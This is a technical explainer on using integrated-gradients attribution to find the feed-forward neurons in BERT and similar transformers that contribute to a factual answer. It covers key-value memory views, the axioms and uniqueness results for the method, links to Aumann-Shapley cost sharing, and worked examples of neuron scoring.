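# Integrated-gradients attribution for finding the neurons that express a fact in a language model

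## Feed-forward neurons, facts and prompts

Integrated-gradients attribution estimates how much each part of a neural network contributes to a chosen output. Researchers apply it to language models (neural networks that assign probabilities to missing or upcoming words) to find which few of their tens of thousands of internal units, called neurons, have the largest effect on a factual answer, such as "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is". Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced this use in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* and named the selected units "knowledge neurons". They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that is tiny by current standards but has the same main parts as its successors.

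### The transformer block

BERT is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the model. In the smaller one, BERT-base, each vector is a list of 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

Each layer is one transformer block with two parts. Attention comes first and carries information between positions: at the blank in "The capital of Ireland is __", it mixes in material from the vectors for "capital" and "Ireland". The feed-forward block follows and works on one position at a time, so whatever it needs from the rest of the sentence has to have arrived already. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

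$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and altering the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, gives the update in this form. It leaves out normalization, a rescaling of the vector that BERT performs after every addition. Normalization aside, the final vector at the blank is the starting vector plus 24 added vectors, two from each layer. The model scores each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary against that final vector, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

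### What counts as a neuron

The feed-forward block consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. Without the bias terms, it is

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \text{gelu}(hW_1)W_2$$

Here $h$ is the 768-number vector at one position. Multiplying it by $W_1$ gives 3,072 numbers. The function GELU then acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero. Multiplying the result by $W_2$ gives 768 numbers again, which are added to the residual stream.

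The neurons in each layer are the 3,072 values after GELU and before $W_2$. Each neuron has its own column of $W_1$, which determines when it is active, and its own row of $W_2$, which determines what it adds to the layer's output. The term excludes the 768 entries of the residual stream and everything inside attention. BERT-base has 12 layers, so it has 36,864 neurons.

The feed-forward block runs at every position, so each neuron has a separate activation for each token of the sentence. Dai and colleagues consider only the activations at the blank, where the model predicts the answer. This limits the count to 36,864 activations per prompt, but it leaves out what the same neurons do at other tokens, such as "Ireland".

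### Keys and values

Why look for facts in this part of the network at all? Most of the motivation comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. On their reading, a neuron's column of $W_1$ is a "key", a pattern against which the block compares the incoming vector, and its row of $W_2$ is a "value", a vector that the block adds in proportion to the match. The whole block is then a weighted sum,

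$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ its value vector. As algebra this is just the matrix product written out, and nobody could object to it. The empirical claim is that the keys and values mean something individually.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer next-word model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, and retrieved the 25 training-text passages that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers had more to do with meaning, such as text about television shows.

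The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers projected each value vector onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top-ranked word matched the next word in the passage that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess, but the great majority of neurons still didn't match. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top word differed from every individual neuron's top word. There may therefore be no single neuron that holds "Dublin", and it is safer to ask how much each neuron contributes.

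In BERT, for example, a key can look like a fact. Dai and colleagues connect two neurons, number 2,141 in layer 9 and number 1,122 in layer 10, with the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Among web sentences that contained both names, with "Dublin" blanked out, the ones that activated the pair most called the city Ireland's capital (6.36 for the top sentence). A sentence about enjoying a "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city came last, at −0.30. Dai and colleagues' table describes these numbers as average activations, which cannot be quite right, since GELU never goes below about −0.17. They may be sums over the two neurons or values from before GELU, but the ordering is informative in either case.

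Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum over neurons and finds the neurons almost as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations in more readable units. Dai and colleagues suppose that the key-value pairs store facts, which is a stronger claim than that they affect answers.

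### From one activation to a word's probability

A second paper from the same line of work, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, traces what one neuron does to the output. Let $e_w$ be the vector that the model uses to score word $w$. When neuron $i$ adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, the score of $w$ changes by

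$$e_w \cdot m_i v_i = m_i \,(e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. It ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the neuron favours each word. The activation $m_i$ depends on the input and scales the second factor by the same amount for every word. Because softmax exponentiates scores, a change to a word's score multiplies its unnormalized probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

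With invented numbers: suppose $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 0.2 for "Dublin" and −0.1 for "London", and the neuron's activation is 3. The score of "Dublin" rises by 0.6 and that of "London" falls by 0.3. The first word's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$, the second's shrinks by a factor of about 0.74, and the odds of "Dublin" against "London" improve about 2.5 times. At an activation of zero the neuron adds nothing and both words keep their old scores. (This is what makes zero a natural starting point for the attribution method, which scales a neuron's activation up from there.)

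Geva and colleagues measured the size of these pushes in a 24-layer GPT-2, in cases where a feed-forward block raised the model's eventual answer to first place. The block's ten largest contributions changed that word's score by 1.3 on average, with individual changes ranging from −4.9 to 8.5. Ten random neurons had an average effect of 0.01. Most neurons therefore have little effect on a given word's score, and some of the most active ones lower the score of the eventual answer.

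This arithmetic covers only the direct route from a neuron to the output. A neuron in layer 3 also changes the input to layers 4 through 12, which can amplify or cancel its contribution. BERT has another small layer between its last block and the vocabulary, so the dot product is an approximation even for top-layer neurons. Any measure of a neuron's total contribution must include the indirect routes too.

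### Gated neurons in current models

Current models mostly use a different feed-forward block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix with two and multiplied their outputs together, number by number. The most common version, SwiGLU, is

$$\text{FFN}(h) = (\text{Swish}(hW) \otimes hV)\,W_2$$

where Swish is a function shaped much like GELU and $\otimes$ is the number-by-number product. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe gated blocks of this kind as the default in modern large language models, and trace their advantage mainly to faster training. A neuron is still one of the numbers that enter $W_2$, but it is now a product of two projections of the same input, the gate $hW$ (after Swish) and the plain projection $hV$. Neuron counts also stop being comparable between designs. To make room for the third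 matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 at equal model size.

The sign of an activation matters more in these models. A GELU neuron's activation is either clearly positive or close to zero, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative. A gated neuron has two keys, one for the gate and one for the plain projection, and a single value vector. If the gate is large and the plain projection is well below zero, the neuron subtracts its value vector from the residual stream. The same neuron might therefore raise the probability of "Dublin" in one sentence and lower it in another.

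*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes a gated neuron's direct contribution to a target direction as the product of three numbers: the gate after its nonlinearity, the plain projection, and the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the target. The product of the first two takes the place of $m_i$ in the older formula.

### Facts as triples and prompts

Identifying which neurons matter for a fact requires a standard form for facts, usually a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) established the testing procedure with a benchmark named LAMA, which turns each triple into a sentence with one token missing and checks how highly the model ranks the right token. Each relation has a template with slots for the two entities. *BEAR* (2024) gives LAMA's template for the "capital of" relation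 as "X is the capital of Y", with the blank in place of Y. The city is the head in this relation, so the model has to supply the country.

Fill-in-the-blank prompts suit BERT because they resemble its training. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a large body of text, mostly by replacing them with a special marker, and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides, so the blank can be anywhere in the sentence. Autoregressive models, which include GPT-2 and practically every current chatbot, predict the next word from the words before it, so the answer has to come last. "The capital of Ireland is" works for both kinds of model. A template such as "Y and its product X", where the missing tail is the manufacturer Y, works only for models like BERT and has to be rewritten for a next-word model. A next-word model's prediction comes from the last token of the prompt,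 so that is the position to examine instead of the blank.

Dai and colleagues took their prompts from PARAREL, a dataset for testing whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built it for *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). For each of 38 relations, they started with LAMA's single template, added the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, searched Wikipedia sentences for more wordings, and had annotators write others. The dataset has 328 templates, with 2 to 20 per relation. The facts come from T-REx, a collection of triples matched to Wikipedia abstracts. BERT was also trained on English Wikipedia, so its training text probably included many of these facts.

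Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four templates and kept 34. Filling the remaining templates with 27,738 facts produced 253,448 prompts. Their reported average of 8.63 templates per relation appears to be carried over from the original dataset, since it matches the figure Elazar and colleagues give for all 38 relations (328 divided by 38). Dropping the four relations with the fewest templates should raise the average above 9. The method does not depend on this number.

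BERT's answers depend heavily on a prompt's wording. Even when Elazar and colleagues restricted BERT-base to plausible answers for each relation, it gave matching answers to only 58.5% of template pairs. It was right 45.8% of the time on LAMA's own templates, but only 27.0% of the time if every template for a fact had to succeed. A neuron that affects "Dublin" in one sentence may have more to do with that sentence than with the fact about Ireland, so it helps to use many wordings per fact. For a large share of the facts in PARAREL, BERT does not rank the correct answer first, but a neuron can still raise or lower that answer's probability.

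### Gradient and ablation

One of the two basic ways to measure a neuron's effect on that probability is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes when the neuron's activation changes by a very small amount. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the probability of "Dublin" by 0.0002, the gradient is about 0.02. A single backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives the gradient for every neuron.

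Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then reruns the model. If setting a neuron to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.45, the neuron contributed 0.15 on that prompt, including its indirect effects. Zhang and colleagues call such interventions the gold standard for localization, but they also note that the computation required grows with the number of parts tested. Ablating BERT-base's neurons one at a time takes 36,864 reruns for a single prompt.

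The gradient takes much less computation, but it only measures the effect of small changes to the current activation. The probability may not fall in a straight line as the activation is reduced to zero, so the gradient can be a poor guide to the total drop. Dai and colleagues' score instead adds up gradients along the way from zero to the actual activation. They used it to look for which of the 36,864 neurons matter for "Dublin" in the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __".

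## Integrated gradients and the rules it satisfies

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method adds up gradients between a starting value and the actual one. They used it to score a network's inputs, such as pixels or words, and Dai and colleagues later applied it to neurons. The method works for any function with gradients, so functions of one or two variables are enough to show how it behaves.

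### The problem with a single gradient

Suppose a probability depends on one input $w$ through $P = \text{sigmoid}(4w)$, where the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, $P$ rises from 0.500 to 0.982. Since $w$ is the only input, it accounts for the whole change of 0.482.

A cheap way to estimate this is to take the gradient at $w = 1$ and multiply it by the distance $w$ has moved. The gradient is $4P(1-P)$, which gives an estimate of 0.071, about a seventh of the true change. Most of the rise happens early, and by $w = 1$ the curve has almost levelled off:

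| $w$ | $P$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.420 |
| 0.75 | 0.953 | 0.181 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.071 |

Sundararajan and colleagues use a more extreme case, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the function's only input would get no credit. Language models have the same problem, because softmax probabilities also flatten out near 0 and 1.

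The remedy is to collect the gradient over the whole interval:

$$\int_0^1 4P(1-P)\,dw = P(1) - P(0) = 0.482$$

With one input, the integral gives the change in output, which subtraction would give more simply. The method is useful with many inputs because it divides that change among them.

### The formula, the path and the baseline

Let $F$ be the function, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ a reference input, the baseline. The score of input number $i$ is

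$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the large brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, so all inputs change in proportion. The integral is the average gradient for input $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in input $i$. An input that equals its baseline value doesn't change, so it always scores zero. If the baseline is a black image, for example, the black pixels in a photograph of a blackbird score zero.

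The baseline should represent the absence of what the scores are meant to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for vision models and an all-zero word vector for text. They acknowledge that the zero vector isn't a valid input to a text model, but argue that it is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They also advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. In the sigmoid example, the output at the baseline is 0.5, and the score of 0.482 accounts only for the rise above that.

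In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equal steps, taking the gradient at the far end of each one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

For the sigmoid, four steps give 0.364 and 20 steps give about 0.459. Both are too low because the gradient falls as $w$ grows, so it is smallest at the far end of each step, where the sum uses it. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.482 with the same 20 evaluations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using far-end sums with only 10 steps.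 On the sigmoid, that would give 0.435, about 10% too low. This error could also change a ranking, because it lowers the scores of inputs whose effect levels off but not the scores of inputs with a constant gradient.

### Six rules for an attribution method

One way to test such scores is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output drops. If it doesn't, the scoring method may be at fault, but the model may also be behaving oddly, or the deletion may have produced an image unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separated these explanations, so they turned to axioms, rules that any reasonable method should obey.

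| Rule | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one place and their outputs differ, that place gets a nonzero score. | For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, going from 0 to 2, the score of $x$ cannot be 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for every input give equal scores. | It makes no difference whether a network computes $x + x$ or $2x$. |
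| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. | If two models give an input 0.2 and 0.4, their average gives it 0.3. |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero. | For $F = x_1^2$, the score of $x_2$ is 0. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores. | For $\text{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two scores match. |
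| Completeness | The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. | For $x_1x_2$, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the scores are ½ and ½, and the output rises by 1. |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six rules. Its scores depend only on the function's gradients, which are the same however the function is programmed. The scores are linear in the function because differentiation and integration are both linear. An input with no effect gets a score of zero because its gradient is zero everywhere. Symmetry holds because two inputs that start at the same value and end at the same value stay equal all along a straight line.

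Older methods broke at least one rule. A single gradient violates sensitivity, as the levelled-off function shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backward through the network one layer at a time, get around flat regions by using large differences in place of gradients, but then the result can depend on how someone happened to build the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of examples:

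$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ whenever $x_1$ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then turns both into zero, so $f$ and $g$ always have the same output. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. Each of the two older methods assigns different scores for $f$ and $g$.

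### Why the scores add up

Completeness is the rule that makes the size of a score meaningful. It let Sundararajan and colleagues report, for a chemistry model that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given target, that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs contributed −3%. Without completeness, these percentages would have no fixed total.

The proof rests on the fundamental theorem for line integrals. If one follows a path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the gradient in the direction of travel, the total is the difference in $F$ between the two ends:

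$$\int_\gamma \nabla F \cdot d\gamma = F(x) - F(x')$$

On the straight line, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, each input $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$. Writing out the product on the left gives one term per input:

$$\int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\,(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$$

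The argument also applies outside neural networks. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide a system-wide quantity among the system's agents. The argument also gives a practical check on numerical scores. If they don't add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$, the sum used to approximate the integral has too few steps.

The original proof has a gap. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, and Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough. For example, Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ causes a different problem because its partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which integrated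 gradients follows from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by assuming that the function cannot change faster than some fixed rate and has a gradient at almost every point of the path itself. The gap doesn't matter in practice for BERT and most current language models, since GELU, Swish and softmax are smooth.

The proof works for any smooth path, not only a straight line. The scores always have the right total, but how they split it depends on the path, so completeness doesn't determine which split is right. For $x_1x_2$, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. If $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ changes, the path runs along the bottom edge of the unit square, and $x_2$ gets the whole total.

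### Aumann–Shapley cost sharing

Economists had already studied this problem for costs. Suppose two towns with demands of 1 and 3 units must split the cost of a shared water system, and that cost is the cube of total demand, $(x_1 + x_2)^3 = 64$. In a 1974 book, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed one way to split it. Both demands grow from zero in proportion, and at every moment each town pays the marginal cost of its own growth. This comes to 16 per unit for each town, so the bills are 16 and 48. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind attribution methods, writes this charge in the same form as the integrated-gradients formula, with the baseline in place of zero demand and the network's output in place of the cost.

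The Shapley value, an older and better-known method, connects the towns one after the other and averages each town's added cost over all possible orders. The small town adds 1 to the cost if it comes first and 37 if it comes last, so it pays the average, 19, and the large town pays the remaining 45. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) restates the classical result that if one splits the participants into ever smaller ones and computes the Shapley value each time, the results converge to the Aumann–Shapley value. Intuitively, when thousands of tiny demands arrive in random order, about the same fraction of each town's demand has arrived at any point, so their combined demand follows the straight line.

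Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree sharply on a function of a few inputs. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the entire change of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. Their stronger argument for integrated gradients is that the Shapley value takes more computation. With $n$ inputs, it averages over $n!$ orders, and evaluating even one order takes $n$ runs of the network.

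### Does only one method satisfy the rules?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms leave an analyst very little choice of method, but neither of the two claims they made for this holds as stated. The first is that path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness. The second is that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy every rule.

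The claim about path methods relies on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) re-examined the theorem's assumptions in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Friedman's cost functions never decrease, because serving more demand cannot cost less, and his cost shares are never negative. But a network's output can fall when an input rises, and attribution scores must be allowed to be negative.

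The difference matters, because without Friedman's restrictions some strange methods satisfy all four rules. Lundstrom and colleagues take $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and a path that makes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the output stays at 0 and neither input earns anything.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 and earns 1.
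3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), $x_2$ lowers the output back to 0 and earns −1.

The scores are 1 and −1. They add up to the correct total of zero, but $x_2$ has a negative score although it starts and ends at the same value. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction, and averages of such paths. These can't produce a negative score on a function that never decreases. The detour method is therefore outside the family that the theorem describes, yet it obeys implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that obeys these four rules follows some path or average of paths, detours included.

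One more axiom, non-decreasing positivity, restores the claim: if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline toward their actual values, no input may get a negative score. The methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the monotone path methods and their averages. The proof covers continuously differentiable functions, and an extension covers networks with ReLU and max under a technical condition. The axiom seems mild, but it rules out methods that use paths where a value reverses direction, and such paths occur in practice. In conductance, a variant that scores internal neurons while the network's inputs move along the straight line, a neuron's value can rise and fall on the way.

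The claim that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The symmetry rule applies only when two inputs have the same baseline and the same value, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others. Lerma and Lucas disprove uniqueness by constructing such a method, though they admit that it is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) offers a practical alternative that adapts the path to the function to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes curved paths of its own, still repeats the original theorem, with the qualification that other paths may also satisfy symmetry for a specific function.

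*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) strengthens the earlier case for the uniqueness of integrated gradients by proving that it is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that scores don't change when someone converts a coordinate of the input, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. Such conversions can turn any baseline and input into all zeros and all ones, as long as the two differ in every coordinate, so the path must have the same shape in every case. Between all zeros and all ones, every coordinate has the same start and end, so symmetry forces the path to be straight.

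Another of their theorems combines completeness, linearity and dummy with symmetric monotonicity, without assuming a path. Symmetric monotonicity compares two inputs, which may belong to the same function or to different ones. If the output rises at least as fast with the first input as with the second everywhere between baseline and input, the first must get at least as high a score per unit of change. In the water example, a unit of demand from either town always has the same effect on the cost, so both must pay the same price per unit. The Aumann–Shapley price is 16 for both. The rule excludes the Shapley value, under which one town pays 19 per unit and the other pays 15.

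Sarpong and Commey object that every such characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This is too strong about the path, because the theorem about symmetric monotonicity doesn't fix it in advance. But someone who doesn't care about attribution per unit of change in an input has no reason to accept that axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and they suggest reading the less common axioms as descriptions of the situations in which integrated gradients is the right choice.

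### What the axioms do not guarantee

All these theorems apply once a baseline has been chosen. Sarpong and Commey return to $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the scores are ½ and ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 with a baseline of (1, 0). Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom because each describes the change from a different baseline, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either baseline. The choice matters in practice. On synthetic data with a known correct answer, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports that scores got worse as the baseline moved from the true counterfactual toward all zeros.

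Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that their axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method, but it rules out only artifacts that break one of the axioms. A low score doesn't show that an input is unnecessary. In the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), $x_2$ scores zero, yet setting it back to its baseline value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sensitivity allows this because it covers only cases where one input differs from the baseline, and here both do.

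Inputs can also receive equal scores in functions that combine them differently. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of ½ each for both the product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. But resetting one input to zero reduces the product to 0 and the average only to ½. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

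## Computing a neuron's score for one fact

Dai and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a neuron's activation instead of an input, with zero as the baseline. They keep the prompt fixed and use the probability of the correct answer as the output.

### The formula

Let $x$ be the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __" and $y^*$ the correct answer, "Dublin". Neuron number $i$ in layer $l$ is $w_i^{(l)}$, and $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ is its activation at the blank when the model runs normally. Dai and colleagues start by treating the probability of the answer as a function of this one activation:

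$$P_x(u) = \text{probability of } y^* \text{ on prompt } x \text{ with the neuron's activation set to } u$$

To evaluate it, a program runs the model on the prompt, overwrites the neuron's activation at the blank with a chosen number $u$, and lets the rest of the network continue from there. The score is

$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\, \overline{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

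The number $\alpha$ sets the neuron to a fraction of its normal activation. If that activation is 3, then $\alpha = 0.5$ holds the neuron at 1.5. The derivative measures how fast the probability of "Dublin" changes with the neuron's activation at that point. The integral and the factor in front work as they do for inputs.

Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps:

$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) \approx \frac{\overline{w}_i^{(l)}}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P_x\big(\tfrac{k}{20}\, \overline{w}_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}$$

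As written, the procedure for one prompt is:

1. Run the model normally and record the activations of all 36,864 neurons at the blank.
2. Set one neuron to 1/20 of its recorded activation.
3. Run the model forward to get the probability of "Dublin", then backward to get the gradient of that probability with respect to the neuron.
4. Repeat with 2/20, 3/20 and so on, up to the full activation.
5. Average the 20 gradients and multiply by the recorded activation.
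6. Do the same for every other neuron.

In an invented example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the model's score for "Dublin" before softmax, without affecting the score of any other word. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.450 when the activation is 0, it is 0.599 when the activation is 3. Between those two activations, the gradient of the probability with respect to the activation stays between 0.048 and 0.050 and averages 0.0495, so the neuron's score is 3 × 0.0495, or about 0.149.

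A neuron with a positive activation gets a negative score if activating it lowers the probability of "Dublin" overall, perhaps because it raises the probability of "London". A neuron with a negative activation gets a positive score if returning it to zero would make "Dublin" less likely. This second case matters mainly for gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative. Dai and colleagues keep only neurons with high positive scores, so their lists leave out neurons whose activations make the correct answer less likely.

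The formula uses the probability of the correct answer even when the model gives another answer a higher probability. It covers only activations at the blank, but the gradient includes every path from there to the output. In BERT, attention works in both directions, so a layer-3 neuron at the blank can change the vector for "Ireland" in layer 4, which can then change the vector at the blank in layer 5. In a next-word model, earlier tokens receive nothing from later ones, so a neuron at the last token of the prompt can affect the next word only through later layers at the same position.

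### What the score equals for a single neuron

Taken literally, the formula changes one neuron and leaves the rest of its layer alone. This is the one-neuron path, and on it the integral has a simple value. Dropping the indices and substituting $u = \alpha\overline{w}$ gives

$$\overline{w}\int_0^1 P_x'(\alpha\overline{w})\,d\alpha = \int_0^{\overline{w}} P_x'(u)\,du = P_x(\overline{w}) - P_x(0)$$

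The score exactly equals the probability with the neuron at its actual value minus the probability with the neuron set to zero. In the example, that is 0.599 − 0.450 = 0.149. As with the single-input sigmoid, subtraction is simpler than integration, because one extra forward run with the neuron set to zero gives the same number without approximation error.

*Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, a university programming tutorial, performs this ablation in a few lines of code. It loads BERT-base, sets neuron 1,094 in layer 9 to zero at the blank in "Raymond is selling __ sketches", and compares the probabilities of words such as "this" and "these" before and after. The method works for grammar as well as facts, and the tutorial calls this neuron "the plural neuron". The tutorial divides each change by the original probability, whereas the attribution score is the change itself. A fall from 0.60 to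 0.45 is a relative change of −25%, but a score of 0.15.

### Scaling a whole layer

On the whole-layer path, a program multiplies all 3,072 activations of a layer at the blank by the same $\alpha$. The probability is now a function of all of them, and neuron $i$ gets

$$\text{Attr}_i = \overline{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\overline{w}_1, \ldots, \alpha\overline{w}_n)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

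where $n = 3{,}072$. The only change from the one-neuron formula is that the other neurons also move while the gradient for neuron $i$ accumulates. Because of completeness, the scores in the layer add up to the effect of setting the whole layer to zero at the blank:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Attr}_i = P_x(\overline{w}_1, \ldots, \overline{w}_n) - P_x(0, \ldots, 0)$$

Each score is one neuron's share of the combined effect of all the neurons in its layer, and it generally differs from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

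Two toy cases show how much the scores from the two paths can differ. Suppose only two neurons in the layer matter, with activations $a = b = 1$, and the output rises from 0 to 1 when both are active. The output is $a + b - ab$ if either neuron is enough by itself, and $ab$ if both are needed.

| Output | One-neuron scores | Whole-layer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: $a + b - ab$ | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
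| Both needed: $ab$ | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

For the one-neuron score of $a$, $b$ stays at 1. If either neuron suffices, the output $a + b - ab$ is 1 whatever $a$ is, so $a$ scores 0. If both are needed, the output $ab$ equals $a$, so $a$ scores 1. On the whole-layer path, both activations equal $\alpha$, so the gradient for $a$ is $1 - \alpha$ in the first case and $\alpha$ in the second. Both gradients average ½ over the path, so $a$ scores ½ in either case.

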